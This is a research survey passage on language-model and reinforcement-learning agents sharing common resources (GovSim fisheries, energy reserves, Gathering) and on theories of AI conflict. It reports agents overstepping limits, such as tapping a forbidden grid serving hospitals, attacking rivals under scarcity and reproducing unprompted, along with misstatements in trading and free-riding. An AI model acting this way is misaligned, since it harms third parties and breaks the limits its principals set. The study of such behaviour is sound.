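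However, a few exploiters do not necessarily ruin the resource. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test on Melting Pot's open map in which five copies of a trained agent shared six apple bushes with two exploiters. The copies kept more bushes alive for longer and collected more apples than agents trained by standard methods. The researchers chose the best agent from ten training runs, so an agent from a typical run may well do worse.

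## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

The agents in the previous section needed thousands of episodes to learn how to harvest an orchard. A language model can read the rules before its first harvest, work out how much the group can take without depleting the resource, and talk to the other users. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether groups of language-model agents could sustain a shared resource.

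### How GovSim works

Five agents, all running the same model, play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tonnes, and the program removes all five catches together. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one tonne at a time at random. The fish left in the lake then double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. The lake collapses permanently if its stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a run lasts at most twelve months.

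After each harvest, a mayor reports each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. They can propose limits, but nothing enforces them. Each tonne of fish earns $1,000, and each agent's stated goal is to earn as much as possible in the long run.

Two other settings use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a pasture with 100 hectares of grass. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make beside a river, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of the water.

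The lake's maximum sustainable yield is 50 tonnes a month. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and double to 100, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and the lake starts the second month with 50. When the agents try to take 15 tonnes each again, they empty the lake and the fishing ends.

Small errors also grow. Suppose one agent takes 11 tonnes instead of 10 in the first month, and every agent takes 10 a month from then on. The lake starts the second month 2 tonnes short, the third 4 short and the fourth 8 short. In the seventh month, the agents take the last fish. To prevent this, they have to notice the shortfall and take no more than half of whatever is in the lake.

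In GovSim, unlike in Hardin's pasture, restraint can be in a selfish agent's interest. If the other four agents each take 10 tonnes of fish a month, the fifth can take the remaining 60 once, or take 10 a month and have 120 by the end of the year. But if it expects each of them to take 20, they will get most of any fish it leaves. The 20 tonnes it left would double to 40, and its share of those next month would be about 8, so it does better to take the 20 now. Restraint and overuse can therefore both be equilibria, as in an assurance game.

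### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. The table gives this rate for every model with at least one such run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
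| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs. Most of the models missing from the table, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, emptied the resource in the first month. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2024 figures don't show what current ones would do.

Groups that kept the resource alive did not always manage it well. In the fishery, some survived partly by leaving fish they could safely have caught. Each agent could have taken 120 tonnes over the year without harming the stock, but GPT-4o's agents caught about 71 tonnes each and GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

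Piatti and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o agents would continue to limit their fishing after a greedy newcomer joined. Four agents fished for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch fell by almost half. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

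### Talk and the hint

Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of conversation by removing the group chat for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their runs. Without it, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. The first harvest comes before the first conversation, so talking could not help the many models that emptied the resource in the first month.

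A hint based on universalization, the moral principle of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it, did more for the weaker models. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by four months. Claude 3 Haiku, which had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, now kept it stocked for the full year in every run.

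However, the hint included both a moral question and the limit, 10 tonnes when the lake is full, so the agents didn't have to do the hardest part of the arithmetic. They may have improved because they thought about everyone's behaviour or simply because they copied the number. Testing a hint with the question but not the number would distinguish these explanations.

The numerical hint did not always help. With it, Llama-3-70B survived every run in the fishery and river scenarios but still depleted the pasture in the first month of every run.

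### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted twelve months, and GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models again failed within two. Among the models new to the test, DeepSeek-V3 came within a tonne of the sustainable maximum of 120 tonnes per agent. GPT-4o-mini's five agents emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tonnes each. With the hint, they took 10 tonnes each per month all year.

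Another test used the same mathematics as the fishing scenario but told a different story, in which five housemates had to give up time to clear away rubbish before it made their house unlivable. Llama-2-13B, both Llama-3 models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini had all failed at fishing, but they kept the house livable for twelve months in every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models respond more strongly to potential losses than to potential gains. They also noticed agents discussing a rota, which never happened in the fishing scenario. Text about shared houses often mentions rotas, so the models may have already known a solution to that problem.

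When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the lake lasted all year. When the other four were GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake lasted an average of only 3.7 months. If one agent takes 20 tonnes in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes. If everyone then takes 10 tonnes a month, the fish run out in month four. Returning to the normal share after overfishing is therefore not enough, and the group has to take less than that until the stock recovers.

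### Agents that cannot talk

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed both the conversation and the hint from GovSim. They used one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with extended reasoning switched off, and compared different instructions for how to think before each harvest. They ran 50 games with each kind of instruction in each setting. The table shows how many of the twelve rounds the resource lasted on average.

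| What the agent does before it harvests | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons briefly about the situation | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predicts what the others will do | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Infers the others' intentions | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Follows "Theory of Scene" | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Under Theory of Scene, an agent first decides whether all the agents draw on the same resource, then whether what one takes is lost to the rest. If both are true, it works out a division that any agent in its position would reach and takes its own share. It does this without predicting what the others will do.

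The gain is large, but it comes partly from the instructions themselves. Yuan and colleagues left out GovSim's hint because it would have supplied the reasoning from outside. But their own method tells agents to divide a contested resource and take a share, which is much of the guidance a group sharing the lake needs. The agents still have to work out how much they can safely take.

In games of 120 rounds, half of the pasture runs under Theory of Scene had ended by round 12 and half of the river runs by round 28. The agents normally divided the sustainable half of the resource among themselves, but then in a single round they divided all of it, as GPT-4o-mini had done at the lake. If the chance of this mistake is the same in every round, about 6 per cent is enough to end half the runs by round 12. Harvesting the right amount on average therefore gives little protection when a single mistake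 is permanent.

### Groups of hundreds

GovSim normally has five agents, because each one must query a model every month. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these queries by having models write strategies in advance, first in words and then as short programs that played the game on their own. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at a low reasoning setting.

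In their common-pool game, each of n players chooses every round between taking 1/(2n) of the stock and taking 1/n. If everyone takes the smaller share, half the stock remains and regrows fully. If everyone takes 1/n, the stock is gone after one round. Under their growth rule, the stock survives in the long run only if more than two thirds of the players take the smaller share.

Switching to the larger share doubles a player's catch for that round, whatever the size of the group. If the others are all holding back, the switch reduces the remaining stock by a quarter in a group of four, but by less than 2 per cent in a group of 64. The temptation to switch therefore grows with the size of the group, as it did for the fishing crews in the formal model.

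When every player used a group-minded strategy, Claude's and GPT's strategies did well in groups of every size up to 256. Gemini's did well in groups of four but achieved only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. In tests in groups of four against every possible sequence of play by the other three players, Gemini's group-minded strategies held back 33 per cent of the time, Claude's 51 per cent and GPT's 67 per cent.

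Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change assistants. After a series of games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. The table shows where this process settled in the common-pool game and two related ones. Welfare is 0 per cent for the worst possible total and 100 per cent for the best.

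| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

In small groups, chance sometimes puts four group-minded users together, and they do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes some selfish users, who earn more than the rest of their group, so the selfish attitude spreads.

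In this study, users ruin the resource by choosing the assistant with the highest payoff, while the models follow the attitude in the prompt. The study is therefore better evidence about competition between users than about what a model would do on its own. Players also cannot communicate and see only how many others held back in the last round, and people often fail to preserve a shared resource under such conditions too.

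### Does better reasoning help?

In the GovSim simulation, models that were better at reasoning about a shared resource sustained it for longer. Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems on skills such as predicting next month's stock and calculating the sustainable limit. Scores on just one set, about choosing a sustainable harvest, explained 92 per cent of the variation in survival time. This correlation does not show that the skills caused longer survival, because larger models tend to be better at most things. However, survival also improved when models received the result of one of these calculations as a hint, which makes a causal link more plausible.

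In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and let them contribute any number to a project. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. In each of the 15 rounds, an agent could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. In the table, an agent is a free rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

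| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Standard | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, free-rode much more than other models on the whole. But o3-mini gave more on average as its reasoning effort rose, which does not fit a simple rule that longer reasoning makes a model selfish. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. The models also differ in many ways besides how long they reason, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the difference.

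The two games also reward different behavior. With all seven agents in one group, a token given to the project returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token, to the giver. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant choice in a single round without sanctions, and an agent that works this out is reasoning correctly. In GovSim's fishing game, an agent that can count on the others to limit their catch earns more by limiting its own. A model that got better at calculating its own advantage would then catch fewer fish but also contribute less to the project.

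This explanation fits both sets of results, though nobody has tested it by running the same models through both games. If it is right, greater capability will help a group when its members don't realise that restraint benefits them. It will do harm when restraint leaves the individual worse off, as it does for Hardin's herders, and members have behaved well only because they hadn't noticed this.

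### Three causes of collapse

An empty lake does not reveal why the agents emptied it, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Some agents fail to work out how much harvesting the resource can sustain. Yuan and colleagues found that in the first round of the pasture game, agents with the plainest instructions each asked for about half the grass, whether the group had 5 agents or 100. Half is the right amount for a shepherd using the pasture alone, so the agents had accounted for regrowth but not for the others' harvests. When sharing fish, GPT-4o-mini accounted for the other agents but divided up the fish that needed to be left to breed. Agents like these need better information or a limit that someone else has calculated.

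Other agents expect their neighbours to take too much. Yuan and colleagues report that agents told to predict the others' behaviour often predicted heavy grazing and harvested early to get ahead of it. This was reasonable given the forecast, but all the agents ran the same model and reached the same forecast, so their early harvesting made it come true. Prediction was not always harmful, however, since in every setting the resource lasted longer with agents that tested several hypotheses about the others than with agents that only reasoned briefly about the situation. Communication probably helps in GovSim partly because it removes the fear that others will take too much.

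An agent may also understand the resource, expect restraint from others and take too much anyway. o1-mini came close to this in the contribution game. It wrote that the others had usually given around 10 tokens and concluded that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". It already had the facts, so better information would not have changed its choice, but a different goal or a rule with consequences might have.

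Researchers could separate the causes of overharvesting by asking each agent, before it harvests, for the sustainable limit and a forecast of the others' catches. An agent that gives the wrong limit has misunderstood the resource. One that gives the right limit but predicts that the others will overharvest is taking too much because it expects them to. One that gives the right limit and an accurate forecast but still overharvests has chosen to. A model's written answers don't always reflect what determines its choice, so researchers would also need to change the limit or the forecast and check whether the agent's harvest changes as its answers imply.

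### From games to deployed agents

A lake shared by five fishermen is a textbook example of the commons, and Hardin's own example was a pasture. Both are common in language models' training data. A model might recognise the problem and give the well-known answer, which would make it seem more careful than it would be with an unfamiliar resource, such as a company's testing machines.

The results do not suggest that recognizing the scenario reliably helps. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every fishery run and failed in every pasture run, although the pasture is the more famous version. Several weaker models did better in the rubbish scenario, the least familiar one, than in the fishery. Familiarity could also do harm, since the well-known answer to a contribution game is that a rational player gives nothing. The agents in o1-mini's group often justified their choices this way.

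The wording of a scenario affects how well agents manage a resource, even when the underlying mathematics is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture was harder than the lake because the agents had to keep track of both sheep and grass. Translating the fishery scenario into Japanese, by contrast, changed little, as DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months, GPT-4o lasted eleven and GPT-4o-mini again lasted one. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will treat a different resource, even one that works the same way.

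Deployed agents also know less than the fishermen, whose instructions include the lake's capacity, its growth rate and the number of users. An agent that sends requests to a shared service may not know any of these, or even that the service is shared. If it doesn't know the service is shared, it cannot make the calculation that the strongest models in GovSim got right. But many digital resources recover quickly, so a single mistake does far less damage than it does at the lake.

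Willis and colleagues cite a real-world case in which crawlers competing to collect training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. The sites' owners and visitors bore most of the loss, and each crawler's operator had little reason to slow down alone.

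## Does abundance prevent conflict?

Hardin's tragedy needs a crowded pasture, so a large enough pasture might seem to prevent it. People similarly argue that AI agents with enough compute, energy or money will have nothing to fight over. This argument combines two claims. The first is that abundance prevents overuse, in which users together take more than would be best for the group. The second is that abundance prevents conflict, in which users spend effort reducing what someone else can take, for example by cancelling a rival's jobs.

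Overuse and conflict can occur separately. GovSim's fishermen emptied their lake although they had no way to attack one another. In the Commons Game, the agents fired at each other more and more, and the harvest recovered as a result. Evidence that abundance prevents one therefore doesn't show that it prevents the other.

### Supply relative to demand

A larger resource does not by itself prevent overuse, as the formal model of fishing crews shows. In the model, a day of fishing costs c dollars and brings in a − X dollars when the crews fish X days in total. Together, n crews earn 4n/(n + 1)² of the best joint profit. Neither a nor c appears in that fraction, so a richer fishing ground, with a higher a, does not change the share of profit they lose.

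Suppose a rises from $130 to $250 and c stays at $10. The best joint profit rises from $3,600 to $14,400, and ten crews' actual profit rises from $1,190 to $4,760. The crews are better off, but they still lose 67 per cent of what they could have earned, and that loss is four times as large in dollars.

Free entry can even leave the richer ground with fewer fish relative to its capacity. In a logistic fishery, it reduces the stock to 4 per cent of capacity (10/250) on the richer ground, compared with 8 per cent on the original ground.

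These crews have unlimited demand, meaning they want more fish as long as another day pays. Suppose instead no crew wants more than ten days, because its members have other work. Ten crews then fish 100 days. On the original ground, this is far above the joint optimum of 60 days, and together they make $2,000. On the richer ground, the joint optimum is 120 days, so 100 days is no longer overuse. Each crew still lowers the value of the others' catch, but by less than its own fishing earns.

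If each of n users wants at most m units of a resource, selfish users do not overuse it as long as their total demand, nm, is no greater than the joint optimum (the total use that is best for the group). Abundance therefore means a large supply relative to what users want. If demand is not satiable, meaning that it has no such limit, no supply is large enough.

For a resource that grows back, the demand-to-yield ratio makes this precise: the amount users want in total per period, divided by the maximum sustainable yield. The logistic lake yields at most 100 tonnes a year, so five boats that want 16 tonnes each have a ratio of 0.8. The lake can supply them indefinitely unless its stock has already fallen below about 550 tonnes. The capacity-to-population ratio plays a similar role in systems that overload, as in the crossover Johnson found near half capacity.

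### An energy reserve from plenty to scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the demand-to-yield ratio in their energy reserve by changing only the yield. Four copies of one language model each ran a household with solar power and a battery. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so the four together were 11 kWh short. They could request energy from a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Each household could also switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand or put some of its daytime surplus into the reserve.

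The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. They warned the agents that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to preserve it. The agents could not communicate and did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

The researchers set the ratio at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 by changing how fast the reserve refilled. They ran each of three models ten times under each of these four conditions and two others, for 180 runs in total. The table shows the average reserve gap, which measures how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, the level at which it refills fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty every night.

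| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, faster refill | Ratio 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed and drained it when it could not. For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. In 29 of the 30 runs at 1.2 and the normal level of reasoning, the agents almost emptied the reserve at some point. This raised their costs later, since over 90 per cent of their use of expensive backup electricity came in the second half of the run.

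The sharp change at a ratio of 1 is mostly arithmetic. The rules capped each agent's request at what it still needed after using its battery. Agents that requested exactly that amount, without planning ahead, would also preserve the reserve at a ratio of 1.0 and drain it at 1.1. Ignoring wear on the reserve, their gaps would be about 0.32 at 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2. Grok's agents came close to both figures, so they may have requested what they needed each night. The experiment is good evidence that abundance prevents overuse by agents with limited demand, but it did not test agents whose demand is unlimited.

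#### Whether the agents could have avoided depletion

At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve could replace at most 9.17 kWh a night, 1.83 kWh less than the households needed. The reserve could have lasted if each agent had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of its flexible demand a night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the single policy for all four agents that maximised their joint service over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy had a reserve gap of zero at all four ratios.

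The ideal self-interested users in the paper's other calculation also preserved the reserve at 0.95. But at 0.90, their gaps under the two scarce conditions were 0.36 and 0.58, almost the same as Grok's. The researchers therefore compare the models to impatient optimisers, though they note that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

Another possible explanation is that the models, which did not know how long the run would last, expected it to be short. In that case, draining the reserve was not obviously a mistake. Even a perfectly patient agent would use a factor of 0.90 if it thought every round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last.

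The gaps grew in the faster-refill condition, so slow refilling did not cause them. In that condition, the researchers raised the households' shortfall to 16.2 kWh a night, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The larger gaps make sense because the reserve was no larger but now lost at least 2.7 kWh a night. The comparison with impatient optimisers fits less well here, since even those with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of only 0.19.

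More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok, so it is not a dependable remedy for scarcity, at least for these models.

### The Gathering game

The households could drain the reserve but could not attack one another. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) describes an earlier DeepMind experiment in which two agents could attack each other in a video game called Gathering. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected. A new apple appeared in the same place after a fixed number of steps, however many others remained, so the agents could not permanently deplete the supply. An agent could remove its rival from the game for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself.

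The researchers varied how long apples took to regrow and how long agents stayed out after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired less often when apples regrew quickly, and so were abundant, or when the time-out was short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, the rate nearly always rose.

Leibo and colleagues then paired agents from the peaceful conditions with agents from the aggressive ones. Where the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, unlike a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one.

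When apples regrew very quickly, even patient agents did not learn to attack. One agent could not keep up with the regrowth on its own, so it gained nothing by removing its rival. This supports the claim that abundance prevents conflict, but picking speed limited each agent's demand, much as actual needs limited the households' demand. More apples do not always prevent conflict. In the Commons Game, agents that first fired when apples were scarce later attacked when apples were more plentiful.

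The researchers also compared neural networks of two sizes, and the larger ones attacked more. They explained that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching prey together. The larger networks cooperated more in this game because hunting together was the harder skill. A larger network therefore seems to have helped agents learn the harder behavior, whether it was hostile or cooperative. The standard network had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

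### Why patience can favour attack

Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily in Gathering, although patience usually makes a user harvest less. Attacking and leaving fish in the water both give up something now for a later benefit, and a patient user gives that benefit more weight.

Suppose two agents each collect half an apple per step, and either would collect a whole one if alone. One of them spends ten steps chasing its rival, collecting nothing, and then has the apples to itself during the rival's 25-step time-out. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker gives up the equivalent of 4.8 apples now and gains 10. At 0.9, it gives up 3.3 and gains only 1.6, so a less patient agent does better to keep picking. If the time-out lasted only five steps, the patient agent would gain just 2.2 apples, and attacking would be a mistake for it too.

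This is compatible with the folk theorem, which implies that patient users can sustain cooperation through the threat of punishment. A herder who breaks an agreement has to face the others next season, but a rival who has lost everything cannot retaliate. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) describes conflict as an investment in future strength, because the winner gains a lasting advantage and no longer has to spend resources on defence against the loser.

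For example, suppose two users divide a resource worth $100 a season, and each spends $20 a season on guards. Peace then leaves each with $30. If they fight, neither earns anything this season, but the winner gets the whole $100 in every later season and needs no guards. With even odds, fighting is worth 50β/(1 − β) to each user and peace is worth 30/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. So they prefer to fight if β is above 0.6. This is the reverse of the formal model, where the two herders could keep their agreement only if β was high enough.

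McBride and Skaperdas also tested their prediction on people, who chose between a guaranteed payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict. The participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a game that ended after one round.

Abundance can make such contests more wasteful. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) found, in a related model, that losses rise when agents value the future more, start with more resources, or can grow those resources faster. If the resource in the example doubled to $200 and guards still cost $20, peace would be easier to keep, because users would prefer it up to a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.6. But if each user spent twice as much on guards because there was more to protect, the limit would stay at 0.6 and the waste would double.

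### Language models with more or less to share

Experiments have not settled whether abundance makes language models more peaceful. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they had to collect energy to stay alive. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. When energy was abundant, agents often shared it, but agents based on two of the models also sometimes attacked.

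The researchers then put two agents next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, but the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Scarcity led to attacks only in some models, and the prompt's wording mattered about as much as the choice of model.

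*TerraLingua* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its agents, all running one DeepSeek model, also lived on a grid, where they could take energy from each other and leave written notes. Among agents with the same length of memory, those with plentiful food were more aggressive and territorial than those with scarce food. Their populations also died out sooner, after an average of 419 steps instead of 755. But hostile acts were rare under all conditions, and each condition was run only five times. Aggression was highest when food was scarce and agents could not read one another's notes, so communication may have mattered more than food.

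Scarcity may also affect honesty. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents with low stocks had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a misstatement. But the effect depended on which AI model judged the messages. When the researchers combined the judgments of three models, the figure fell to 1.10, a difference from the usual odds that chance could easily explain.

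### Why plenty may not last

Abundance attracts new users. Suppose the ten crews that want ten days each move to the richer fishing ground, where they make $14,000 between them. That profit attracts more crews, and the thirteenth takes the total to 130 days, above the joint optimum of 120. With twenty crews, joint profit falls to $8,000, or 56 per cent of the best possible. Ten crews made the same percentage of their best possible profit on the original ground, so doubling the resource doesn't reduce overuse if the number of crews doubles too.

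AI agents may even create the new users. When Masumori and Ikegami gave GPT-4o-mini agents plenty of energy and the ability to reproduce, the agents' numbers grew exponentially for all 200 steps, though nobody had told them to reproduce. In a later experiment, the researchers allowed reproduction only while there were fewer than 60 agents, partly to prevent such growth. A company can similarly limit how many agents use its servers, but on a public network there may be nobody who can do so, and supply then has to keep growing as fast as the number of users.

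Even a fixed group of agents may have goals with no upper limit. An agent whose task is to repair one program can stop when the program works, but an agent whose task is to maximise profit can always use more compute. Principals can therefore reduce the risk of conflict by giving agents tasks that end and budgets sized to those tasks. This works less well when an agent can never be certain it has finished, because it may keep using resources on further checks.

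Some models take more even when they already have enough. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a model in a simulation where each needed power to survive for 13 turns. When power was plentiful, they began with enough to survive without drawing more. They could also tap a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. Qwen2.5-72B's agents tapped the grid about 20 times per run when power was plentiful, compared with 31 when it was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never tapped it in either case. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of only five of the eleven models tested, and all eleven are now old.

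### Goods that more supply cannot provide

Users may also want something that only one of them can have, such as first place in a ranking or sole control of a codebase, and a larger supply of resources does not remove that conflict. In Gathering, for example, if an agent's reward were its own score minus its rival's, it would gain by removing the rival even if apples were unlimited.

Training could produce such preferences by accident. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own score if that lowers the others' scores by more. Evolutionary theorists have used the same kind of selection to explain spite, the willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone else. Developers could remove such incentives by rewarding absolute results, though they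 would have to do so without making the agents less competitive. Selection for relative performance may return if customers always buy the highest-ranked agent.

### Why rational parties may still fight

If a fight would destroy part of what two parties both want, fighting seems irrational, because both could do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their chances of winning. Clifton asks why AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at least comparable to people's) might still fight. His essay, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war.

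One explanation is that a party has private information about its strength or willingness to fight. Suppose agents A and B dispute a resource worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if B is weak, but only 30 per cent if B is strong. If B is weak, it expects 20 from a fight and will accept an offer of 20, but if it is strong, it expects 60 and will refuse anything less.

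If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers only 20, A keeps 80 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight and A expects 20. The low offer gives A more on average if the chance that B is weak is above one third. A strong B cannot prevent the fight by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

A larger resource can make this gamble more attractive. If the resource is worth 200 and each side still loses 10 by fighting, A has to offer 130 to be sure of peace and keeps 70. An offer of 50 gives A 150 if B is weak and an expected 50 if B is strong, so A now prefers the gamble if the chance that B is weak is above one fifth. The larger resource therefore increases the risk of a fight here as long as both agents want all of it. If each wanted only 40, they would have no reason to fight because the resource would cover both.

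Parties may also fight because they cannot make binding promises. A rising agent might promise not to use its future strength against a rival, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it is strong. The rival may then do better to attack before that happens. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that war can occur for this reason even when both sides know all the facts. If the parties cannot divide what they want, they could draw lots for it, but without a binding agreement the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

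A third danger is that agents commit to incompatible demands. Two agents might each decide in advance to accept no less than 60 per cent of a resource and to punish anyone who offers less. If neither knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, both may act reasonably given what they know and still end up in conflict.

#### Could AI agents avoid these fights?

AGIs might solve some of these problems better than people can. Clifton suggests that an agent could let a rival inspect a copy of it to verify its strength and commitments. If full disclosure would reveal a weakness, both agents could have copies inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the agreement. With these methods, A would not have to guess whether B is strong, and a declining agent would not have to trust a rising one.

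These methods may come too late, however, because AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An agent that stops to make itself more transparent might also fall behind a rival that does not. And a complex system's willingness to fight may be hard to verify without simulations that take a lot of computing power.

Agents could reduce the risk of incompatible demands by making their commitments conditional. For example, they might agree to bargain a second time if their first demands conflict. But they still have to make some commitments before they know what others have committed to. Better ways to make promises binding could even do harm, since they also make threats more credible and may encourage agents to make more threats.

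*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such failures are especially likely between AGIs and people, partly because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and their inner workings hard to interpret. They are less likely between agents on one company's servers, because the company can log what each agent does and its scheduler can enforce a division of resources even if the agents don't trust each other. Agents of competing companies may have no shared scheduler, and each company may have good reasons to keep its agents' abilities and instructions secret.

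## Do stronger agents always dominate?

When users cannot agree on how to share a resource, whether the strongest one wins depends on the kind of strength it has and on what counts as winning. An agent may be stronger because it harvests more efficiently, chooses after the others have committed themselves, can keep them out, or bargains better, and an agent with one of these advantages may lack the rest. A user can also take the largest share of a resource and still earn less than it would have earned with fewer rivals, or with less power over them.

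### A cheap crew and an expensive one

Suppose two of the fishing crews from the formal model share a ground. A day's catch sells for 12 − X dollars, where X is the total number of days they fish. One crew has no costs, and the other pays $3 a day for fuel. As before, each crew adds days until its number of days equals its profit per day. The low-cost crew therefore fishes 12 − X days and the high-cost crew fishes 9 − X days. Adding these gives X = 21 − 2X, so X is 7. The low-cost crew fishes 5 days and earns $25, while the high-cost crew fishes 2 days and earns $4.

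The low-cost crew gets 86 per cent of the profit, but on its own it would fish 6 days and earn $36. Its much weaker rival costs it $11 and earns only $4, so the two crews together earn $7 less than the low-cost crew would alone.

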